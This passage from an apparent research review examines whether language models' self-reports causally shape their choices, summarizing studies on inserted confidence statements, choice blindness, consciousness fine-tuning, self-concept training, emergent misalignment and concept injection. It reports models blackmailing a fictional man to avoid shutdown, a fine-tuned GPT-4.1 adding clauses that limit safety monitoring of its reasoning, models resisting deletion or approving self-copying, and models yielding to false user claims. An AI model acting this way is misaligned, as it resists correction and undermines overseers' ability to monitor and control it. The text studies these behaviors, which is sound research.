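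Later work shows that the effect of an edit depends on where it comes in the reasoning. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut models off early and asked for an answer. With only the first quarter of their reasoning, the models still correctly answered nearly half of the problems they had originally solved. Some wrong answers became right. However, the cue that ended the reasoning had the model state that it had "enough information", which is itself a small self-report written by the experimenter.

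*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point at which the reasoning so far is enough to reproduce the final answer. Corrupting 20% of the text before this point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, and corrupting 50% left it unchanged in only 27%. Corrupting 20% of the text after the point left it unchanged in 95%. The model often challenged or rechecked its answer in this later text, but those passages had little or no influence on the final answer.

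Sometimes the model still needs the later text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut reasoning at the step where the model seemed to have decided. On four sets of tasks with simple answers, its index of how empty the remaining text was ranged from 0.045 to 0.103. On MATH-500 and GPQA, which need more computation, the index was about zero because the cut removed work that the model still had to do.

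One way to express the influence of the whole chain is to compare the model's answer after each partial chain with its answer after the full one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defines

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.17 bits.

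*CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a model's reasoning removes information as well as steps, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two mattered. Models trained to score well on truncation tests learned to put less useful information in their reasoning, so they had to guess when it was cut. Under two such training schemes, only 27% and 30% of the reasoning chains explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under a scheme that scrambled the reasoning instead.

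An experimenter can avoid this by moving text between prompts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions with a note that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They took reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the note, and copied its opening sentences into a prompt that had no note. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, so the copied text had transmitted the note's influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) injected hints into the reasoning of three open models and likewise concludes that written reasoning affects what a model produces.

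None of this is surprising for a statement such as "7 × 8 = 54", because anyone who continues a calculation from that line will get the wrong result. But a sentence such as "I'm not confident" contributes nothing to a calculation, so it could have no effect even in a model whose answers depend on its arithmetic.

### Inserting confidence or doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay came closest to replacing one stated confidence with another before an opt-out. They let nine open models reason about a question and, just before the reasoning ended, added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could then reason further before it either answered or called a search tool. They tested both sentences on each question after the same earlier reasoning, so they could compare the two results directly and did not need the coin toss from the worked example.

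One question was whether Gandhi had watched the television show *Bonanza*. A Qwen3 model had already worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959. The model searched the web to confirm the dates when the sentence of doubt was added.

The effect of the swap is

S = P(tool | doubt) − P(tool | confidence).

S was positive in all 18 combinations of model and task, with a median of 20.6 percentage points. On a reading task, S ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B, which rarely used the tool, to 66.5 points for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Two larger models that the team tested separately, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points.

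Stopping and restarting the reasoning without adding a sentence changed tool use by a median of only 0.3 points, so the interruption itself was not responsible for the effect. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at." usually did little either, but it lowered tool use by 31.4 points in Qwen3-32B on one task, perhaps because it sounds final. The main comparison is therefore between sentences expressing confidence and doubt, both of which mention "my answer". The effect stayed positive in every combination even when the reasoning ended right after the inserted sentence, so it did not depend on the models thinking further about that sentence.

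These models followed the sentence largely whether or not it was true. If a model checked the sentence against its own knowledge, an expression of doubt would not change its decision on questions it could answer. Saxena and Upadhyay compared each decision with the one the model had made without interruption, and counted a change as appropriate if the model delegated a question it would get wrong or answered one it would get right. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of decisions had been changed at random. Qwen3-4B was an exception on the reading task, where 58% of its 134 changes were appropriate, compared with 39% expected by chance. Gemma 4 E4B made 653 changes on that task, and 29% were appropriate, about the share expected by chance.

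The result seems to conflict with the finding that a model's late doubts rarely affect its answer, but the two experiments measured different choices. A model may have settled on an answer and still be undecided about whether to check, and doubt bears more directly on checking. Also, the model produced its own doubts in the commitment study, whereas Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the doubts themselves.

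For that reason, the experiment shows that a statement of confidence *can* control a choice, but it doesn't measure how much the models' own statements usually do. That also depends on how selectively a model makes them. Suppose a model wrote the sentence of doubt on 50% of the questions it would fail and 20% of those it would get right. If the sentence raised delegation by 20.6 points, the model would delegate the questions it would fail about 6 points more often than the others. This is close to the nine models' median difference of 5.6 points when nobody inserted anything. Fairly ordinary self-reports could therefore produce a difference of that size, but a model that rarely comments on its confidence would need some other signal.

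### Stated motives and preferences

Macar and colleagues tested a different kind of self-report by removing it. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before they did so. Deleting such a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may make the same point later. The team therefore regenerated the reasoning until the idea no longer appeared anywhere, and compared the outcomes:

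D = Σₐ p′(a) log(p′(a) / p(a)),

where p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence present and p′(a) is its probability with the idea gone.

For statements about self-preservation, D was about 0.001 to 0.003 in four reasoning models. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and were equally likely, a D of 0.003 in natural logarithms would mean a change of about 4 percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that stated a plan, such as sending Kyle an email, had larger effects. This fits the finding from questionnaires that specific intentions predict behavior better than broad traits, though a plan is also a step in carrying out the task.

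The result shows that the sentences contribute little to the blackmail. The team takes it as a challenge to the idea that self-preservation drives the behavior, but that motive could operate without the sentences, because deleting a statement doesn't change whatever state produced it.

The closest experiment on preferences comes from research on choice blindness. In the original studies, experimenters secretly switched the photograph of a face someone had chosen, and most people did not notice and went on to explain a choice they had not made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same when 50 people compared chatbot responses and did not notice 91% of 200 swaps. Wu then had 15 language models pick the better of two responses. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had chosen the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate.

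Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it for being direct after Wu told it that it had chosen A. When the first reply contained only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models thus seem more likely to stick to their original preference when they have written reasons for it.

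However, Wu made the swap in the user's message, and the model's real choice remained visible above it. The experiment also measured whether the model went along with the user's claim, not what it chose next. Wu cites studies of people that did measure later effects, in which switched faces influenced later choices and switched answers to political questions shifted voting intentions.

No one seems to have published a counterpart for language models, in which an experimenter changes a preference in the model's own reply and then offers it a new choice. For example, if a model writes that it would rather discuss consciousness than coding, the experimenter could swap the two words and then let it choose between letters on those topics. Without such a test, we have no direct evidence on whether a model's stated preferences help cause its choices, even where the two agree.

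Changing what a model believes about itself is easier. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own names with positive words. After a prompt gave Gemini a false identity, its preference for itself over GPT fell almost to zero. The models favored whichever system they took to be "me", even a fictional one. But the identity came from the prompt, not from anything the models had said, and the outcome measured was word association.

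### Controls for inserted statements

A sentence written by an experimenter may not resemble the model's own writing. Macar and colleagues tested the effect of this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing by inserting doubts, ethical concerns and other second thoughts into the model's reasoning. Some of the sentences were handwritten or borrowed from other reasoning, and the model itself generated others at the point of insertion. The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the outcome little on average, while the model's own had much larger effects and eliminated the behavior in some cases. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Experiments that insert handwritten statements of confidence may therefore underestimate the effect of a model's own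 statements.

The same method would work for self-reports. Suppose a model reads a question and rates its confidence in one word, writing "sure" in 70 of 100 runs and "unsure" in the other 30. The activations are identical in every run until the model randomly samples that word. If the model then abstains more often after "unsure", the word must be the reason. This method doesn't require inserting text the model didn't write, but it works only on questions where the model sometimes gives each rating. The rating is limited to one word because a longer expression of doubt might also mention a rival answer.

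A model may also follow any text in its context, whoever wrote it. Models give way easily under pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% in the 13 models with a clean version of this test. To find out whether authorship matters, an experimenter can attribute the same statement to someone else. Saxena and Upadhyay did so with sentences such as "An expert is not confident in this answer." The first-person version changed tool use at least as much as the expert version in 16 of 18 combinations, which would be unexpected if the models were simply deferring to authority. Both sentences were inside the model's reasoning, though, so a stricter test would put the expert's statement in a user's message. Even if the two had equal effects, the model's report would still influence its choice, but only as any other text would.

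An inserted report can also act as evidence. When a competent reader of a question says "I'm not confident", that is a good reason to look for help, so a model that acts on the inserted statement may be reasoning well from a false premise. Experimenters can control for this by making the statement worthless as evidence, for example by telling the model that a coin toss determined it.

The latitude study has a close equivalent, since some of its advice came from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. If c is the model's confidence in its first answer and q is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its confidence should become

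c(1 − q) / (c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q).

When q is 0.5, this equals c, so the advice should change nothing. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, it usually switched to the adviser's choice unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, 80% confidence in an answer should have fallen to 63%, so Gemma should have kept the answer. Yet it usually abandoned answers held with less than 96% confidence. Models can thus respond to a statement far more strongly than it warrants as evidence, and a self-report might still influence them even if it is labeled as the result of a coin toss.

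## Training a self-description and testing untrained choices

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas editing a sentence in a conversation affects only what the model writes after it. An experimenter can therefore train a model on a statement about itself, then check whether it behaves differently in new conversations that don't contain the statement. Transfer tests in animals work similarly. In one, monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgments then bet on their memories too.

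It matters whether the new conversation measures what the model says or what it does. A model trained to say it is conscious may also say that it dreads being shut down, but this is only another statement, unlike changing a document or turning down a task. The trained sentence is normally absent when the model responds, so the words themselves cannot cause either kind of response. Any effect must come from something else the training changed, such as a belief that the sentence expresses or the kind of character the model plays.

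### Claims of consciousness

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claims to be conscious and have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the training pairs did not mention.

The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed objections to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for more autonomy and a lasting memory, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Its stated views did not clearly change on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less.

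The team also trained copies of GPT-4.1 to make other claims. A copy that claimed to be running on a toaster showed no significant change in its preferences, so neither fine-tuning in general nor a strange claim about itself was enough to change them. Another copy claimed to be a conscious human, and it behaved somewhat differently from the copy that claimed to be a conscious AI. This counts against the idea that the training simply made the model more like a person.

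One reader of the team's online summary suspected that the preferences had spread only because the training answers were unlike anything GPT-4.1 would write. A member of the team then retrained the model on answers it had generated itself. The effect became stronger, possibly because the new answers were longer and discussed consciousness more.

The original GPT-4.1 also showed these preferences when told to act as if it were conscious, and much more strongly than the fine-tuned model did. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to play a role. In the questionnaire studies, persona prompts had changed models' self-descriptions far more than their behavior, so the results that involve actions are the most informative here.

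In one task, a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for analyzing AI systems' reasoning for safety purposes. The trained GPT-4.1 sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring and protected the systems' privacy. The training pairs did not cover this topic, and the model changed the proposal itself rather than only stating a view. But inviting a model to contribute its own ideas is close to asking for its opinion. The team found that the model acted on its new preferences only when they prompted it to, and that it kept helping with tasks it said it disliked. The reader who had questioned the training answers also pointed out that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no effect on most of the safety topics in these longer tasks. The training changed many statements in three models, but the clearest evidence that it changed actions comes from the edits GPT-4.1 made when invited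 to contribute.

### What a model takes itself to be

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on a more neutral kind of statement, about what the word "I" refers to. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers: the model's weights (its trained parameters), the running process, the family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. Each answer included a condition for ceasing to exist. A model trained to identify with its weights, for example, learned that it ends when those exact numbers no longer exist anywhere. Another AI system checked all the dialogues to exclude any preference, intention or value judgment.

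The trained models then considered proposals from a maintainer, such as replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. Each proposal would end one of the five things and preserve the other four. In another scenario, the maintainer wanted to shut down the model, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute, either an identical deployment elsewhere or an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

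| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting the proposal that ends it | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |
| No training | – | 47% | 58% |

The five versions act as controls for one another because their training had the same format and length. Rejection fell in 14 of the 20 cases where a proposal ended something the model had not learned to identify with. Models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject the other four proposals. A general rise in self-protection would have made the models reject all the proposals more often.

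Whether a model accepted a substitute also depended on what it identified with. A model that identified with its weights usually accepted the deletion of its own copy if the same weights would keep running elsewhere, but usually refused if they would not. A model that identified with the running process refused in both cases, since the process would stop either way.

These models seem to have used the trained description as a premise. The training defined what would count as their end but did not present it as bad, so the aversion to ending must have come from the original model. The description determined which events the aversion applied to.

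The results on copying are less clear. When a copy would serve no practical purpose, untrained models approved copying themselves 15% of the time and never approved copying an unrelated system. Models that identified with their weights approved copying themselves 53% of the time and copying an unrelated system 29% of the time, increases of 38 and 29 points. For the family, goal and preference versions, the increase for an unrelated system was 57% to 83% as large as the increase for their own copy. Most of the increase in self-copying therefore seems to be a greater willingness to copy AI systems in general, although Hao and Ho conclude that these self-descriptions produce a preference for self-replication.

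All of these outcomes are answers to hypothetical questions with fixed options. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make a successor their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for untrained models. However, no model had a successor to build or access to its own weights. Hao and Ho say they did not test whether the choices carry over to behavior outside the scenarios. The models also gave brief justifications, and any model that restated its self-description before choosing may have been influenced by those words. An experimenter could check this by deleting the restatement, as Macar and colleagues did with statements about self-preservation.

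### Talk of feelings and performance on benchmarks

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to make five small models describe feelings, intentions and a sense of self. They wrote 100 questions and used 90 for training. The original model scored how human-like each answer was. For comparison, they trained other copies with the reward reversed, which made them more machine-like. The questions covered the wish to continue existing, so a trained model's dislike of shutdown would not be an untrained result, whereas it was in *Consciousness Cluster*.

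The untrained outcomes were scores on standard benchmarks, and most differed by less than two percentage points between the human-like and machine-like copies. One test related directly to a training question, "Do you feel resistant when your opinion is denied?" If the rewarded answers expressed such resistance and controlled behavior, the human-like copies should have changed their answers less often when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Instead, human-like copies of Llama changed their answers 2.9 points more often than machine-like ones, and those of Gemma did so 1.6 points more often. The three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

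When the user gave an opinion before the model had answered, all five human-like models were right more often than their machine-like counterparts, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Ishikawa and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance to misleading opinions. But the human-like models also gave a recognizable answer more often, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, which could explain their higher scores without any greater resistance. Because both copies were trained, the comparison also doesn't show whether the human-like training raised the score or the machine-like training lowered it.

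### Training the behavior and asking for a description

In other experiments, researchers train a model to behave a certain way and then ask it to describe itself. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never described the model as a risk-taker. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the models could then report this tendency with significant accuracy. The reports were not in the training data, so they cannot have caused the models to learn the behavior. The experiment shows that training on choices can change a self-report.

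Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with the smallest change to the model that would work. They left the original weights W alone and trained only two lists of numbers, a and b, in one layer:

h = Wx + α(a · x)b.

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output and α is a fixed scale. For any input, the training can only move the output along the single direction b. This was enough for the model trained on risky choices to describe itself as risk-seeking in all of its test responses, and for a model trained to write insecure code to report writing insecure code in 85% of its test responses.

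The team also fitted a steering vector that made the trained answers more likely. Adding it to the original model produced accurate self-descriptions about as often as fine-tuning did, as one would expect if the behavior and the self-description have a common cause. However, a vector that makes the model favor anything related to risk could also make it answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Asking the steered model about someone else's preferences would help check this. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and neither worked well for the other topic, so the models do not appear to have a general mechanism for describing their own habits.

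Plunkett and colleagues tested reports that are harder to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and dislike a large floor area. He chose the option with the higher total

U = Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where ωᵢ is his weight for feature i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, learned from 50 choices per decision-maker and never saw the weights. In separate conversations, the team then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

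| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the team trained each model to report the weights of half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. This training also improved reports about new decision-makers whose preferences the models had not learned through fine-tuning (from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o), so the models had learned something general about reporting weights. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which GPT-5, but not GPT-4o, could describe the weights in its decisions about as well as people can.

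Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports that don't draw on the process that makes the choices. The reports were about a role the model was playing, so they show knowledge of how the model would act as Macbeth rather than as itself.

The setup could also test whether reports affect choices. An experimenter could train the model to report false weights for Macbeth, for instance that he hates high ceilings, and then see which condos it picks. Plunkett and colleagues trained only on accurate reports, so they did not test this.

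An earlier experiment likewise changed behavior and looked for a change in the report. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o and other models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. They then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o received no new training in prediction, but its predictions matched its changed responses 35.4% of the time and its old responses 21.7% of the time, so they had partly followed the change. The skill did not extend to features of longer responses, such as the main character in a story the model would write, and it did not consistently extend to other tests of self-knowledge.

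### Confidence ratings in new subjects and formats

Confidence ratings allow a test closer to the ones with animals, because an experimenter can train a rating in one subject area and test it in another. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They converted this frequency into the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement, and trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state the result as their confidence. The training covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

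Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better on new questions of the same kinds. On mathematics, the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while its accuracy changed little. The team also trained separate copies to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and a third set on both tasks. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence ratings in three subjects not included in the training.

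| Subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The improvement from training on ratings carried over to the new subjects, but the gains were smaller and calibration on misconceptions got worse. Training on comparisons did not improve ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one signal. The models could still have a single signal if they need separate training to use it in each format. The benefit of training on both tasks is consistent with this explanation, but in Llama the combined training made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons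 alone.

Kornell's monkeys kept the same betting icons when they moved from perception to memory tasks, which resembles a model using the same rating scale on a new subject. These models partly managed that. They failed when the form of the report changed, but the monkeys were never tested on such a change, so the results don't show that only the monkeys could transfer their skill.

The study measured only the models' reports. It did not let the models abstain or delegate, so it does not show whether a model that learns to state its confidence more accurately also gets better at deciding when to answer.

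### Does a statement bring a whole character with it?

When training on a self-description changes a model's other preferences, the description may not be the cause. According to an account called the persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes how this would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the model toward malicious characters.

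The same reasoning applies to claims of consciousness. Suppose a model is 95% likely to play an ordinary assistant and 5% likely to play a sentient AI from fiction. The assistant claims to be conscious 1% of the time and objects to shutdown 2% of the time. The sentient AI does so 90% and 60% of the time. If the training works like evidence about which character is speaking, then after a claim of consciousness the probability of the sentient AI is

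(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83%.

Overall, the rate of objecting to shutdown rises from about 5% to 50%. Within each character, however, claiming to be conscious has no effect on objecting. The claim is a marker of the character, which causes both the claim and the objections.

If this account is right, training a model on the preferences should also lead it to make the claim. In the example, training the model to object to shutdown would raise how often it claims to be conscious from about 5% to 55%. A member of the *Consciousness Cluster* team suggested a similar test, which would train a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then ask it whether it is conscious. If the self-description works only as a premise, training on the preference should affect the claim less, because a model can want privacy for many reasons.

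Another reader of the team's summary ran a quicker test, asking the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad each of the 20 outcomes would be for a "conscious AI". Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the fine-tuned model's preferences, so they could account for about 59% of the variation. The reader concluded that the trained model was still mostly ChatGPT, with the added belief that its existing views about conscious AIs now applied to itself. If so, the trained description does affect the model's preferences, by serving as a premise. But a fictional conscious AI would probably want the same things, so the correlation does not rule out the character account. The ratings also come from one prompt, run only once.

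Other experiments show that a model can acquire a preference without any self-description. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Kimi K2.6 on stories in which a human character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The character never mentioned the dislike and still gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the trained model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. In related experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the Assistant. In one set of stories, when someone said "don't", helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows. After training on these stories, the Assistant tended to talk about bees. Being helpful doesn't imply an interest in bees, so the training must have added a new trait to a familiar kind of character. Training could add a claim of consciousness in the same way, without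 replacing the Assistant with another character.

Evidence also suggests that the character matters more than the content of the training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Su and colleagues compared text written in character with matched text that was merely incorrect. The text written in character produced stronger misalignment that spread further.

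But a model trained on harmful examples does not always describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on six sets of harmful examples and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Copies trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked 350 questions ten times each, the copy trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of them, a higher share than the copies that called themselves misaligned.

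The insecure-code copy's choice seems to conflict with Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that a model trained on insecure code usually reported this. The results may differ because Bozoukov's team asked specifically about code, while Weckauff's team asked about the AI in general. Specific self-reports also did better in the questionnaire studies. A model could correctly report that its code is insecure without concluding that it is misaligned.

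Weckauff and colleagues also used the consciousness training pairs, together with the sets of bad financial, medical and sports advice. Training copies of the model to claim consciousness before training them to give the bad advice made them rate themselves as more misaligned than copies trained only on the advice, but it made them hardly any more harmful. A preliminary analysis found that the directions in the model's activations for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, which would allow the behavior and the self-assessment to change separately.

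How far a trait spreads also depends on which parts of the model are trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained trait in the subject they were trained on, p, and in other subjects, q. The two rates roughly followed a line,

z(q) = a + b z(p),

where z again converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. As an illustration, if a were −1 and b were 1, a trait that appeared in 84% of responses on the trained subject would appear in 50% of the others. Training for longer or at a different rate mostly moved models along the same line. But when the team trained only the later layers, the line for unsafe behavior became flatter, so a model could learn the trait well and still carry less of it into other subjects. If characters came only as fixed packages, changing the trained layers should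 not have made this difference.

Hao and Ho's results are the hardest for the character account to explain. A self-protective AI from fiction would presumably resist both deletion and replacement, but their models resisted one and accepted the other, depending on which of five abstract definitions they had learned. If the account assumed a separate character for each definition, it would predict no more than the definitions already do. The account fits claims of consciousness better, because fiction has many conscious machines that fear being switched off, and the trained claim may be only a marker of such a character.

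An invented label would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a model learns from one set of texts that "Velar systems" prefer short tasks, and from another set that it is a Velar system. No existing character has that name, and the second set does not mention tasks. If the model then chose short tasks more often than a copy trained to believe that a different system was the Velar one, the self-description would have contributed to the choice. The model should have to carry out the tasks it chooses, so that its choice is more than another statement of preference.

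## Whether reports come from internal states or from cues in the prompt

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on an internal mechanism for sums near 92. It got the right answer, but when asked how, it described steps it had not used. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this case with floor(5 × √0.64), where the model's description matched its internal computation. A user could not tell from the two explanations alone which one was accurate.

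A self-report can inform a later choice with knowledge about the model only if the report depends on the state it describes. The sentences of doubt that Saxena and Upadhyay inserted changed whether models used a search tool, but they contained no information about what the models knew. To find out where reports come from, researchers have altered models' internal states to see whether the reports change accordingly, and have looked for simpler processes that would produce the same reports.

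### Changing a state and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a form of activation steering called concept injection. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added the vector on only some trials. The prompt was the same either way, so the model could not tell from it whether the vector had been added.

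In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in 20, but even that rate is far below the 20% success rate.

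Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must also affect the report internally, not only through the model's own output, so a model that infers it has been steered because it keeps mentioning bread does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. If an experimenter stimulates whatever makes a model say "love", the model may say "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey asked whether the model noticed an injected thought because a vector for bread does not directly make the model say "yes". He considers this indirect evidence for the fourth requirement, which he did not test directly.

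In another experiment, he did not mention injected thoughts to the model. He wrote "bread" into its reply where the word made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its claim about what it had meant therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But the vector may have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, in which case the model was judging whether the word fit rather than recalling an intention.

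*Don't Ask* tested whether steering changes how eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, rate their own emotions from 0 to 9. The team found a direction for happiness by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be happy and to be sad, and did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. Steering along the matching direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and emotion. The average difference between steering up and steering down was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the emotion. In the two smallest Llama models, the team also steered along 20 random directions of the same length. Only four of the eight emotion vectors had a larger effect than every random one, so some of the change may come from steering in any direction, not from the emotion it represents.

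### Which activations a model can report

Ji-An and colleagues borrowed their method from neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences with labels computed from its own activations:

label = 1 if w · h > c, and 0 otherwise,

where h is the average activation over the sentence, w is a direction chosen by the experimenter and c is a cutoff. After a number of examples, the model had to label a new sentence.

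The sentences described moral and immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". One direction best separated the moral sentences from the immoral ones. The others were principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. The model learned the moral direction fastest and did better on the early principal components than on the later ones. It could also partly control its activations by writing sentences that would receive a given label. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

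Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked directly for the reportable part. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, gives the words that the activation tends to make the model say now or later. Each word has its own direction, and only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The team uses the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

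When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The team also split ordinary concept vectors, made with Lindsey's method, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the team held the J-space fixed.

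The method selects directions for their effect on later words, so they will have some link to what the model writes. It is more surprising that the model also uses them in reasoning it doesn't write out. When the team told models to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, although neither was in the output.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although the training had not covered that behavior. Removing the newly learned J-space content largely reversed the improvement. The model had not written the principles in those conversations, so the training seems to have changed an internal state that affects both what the model would say if interrupted and what it does.

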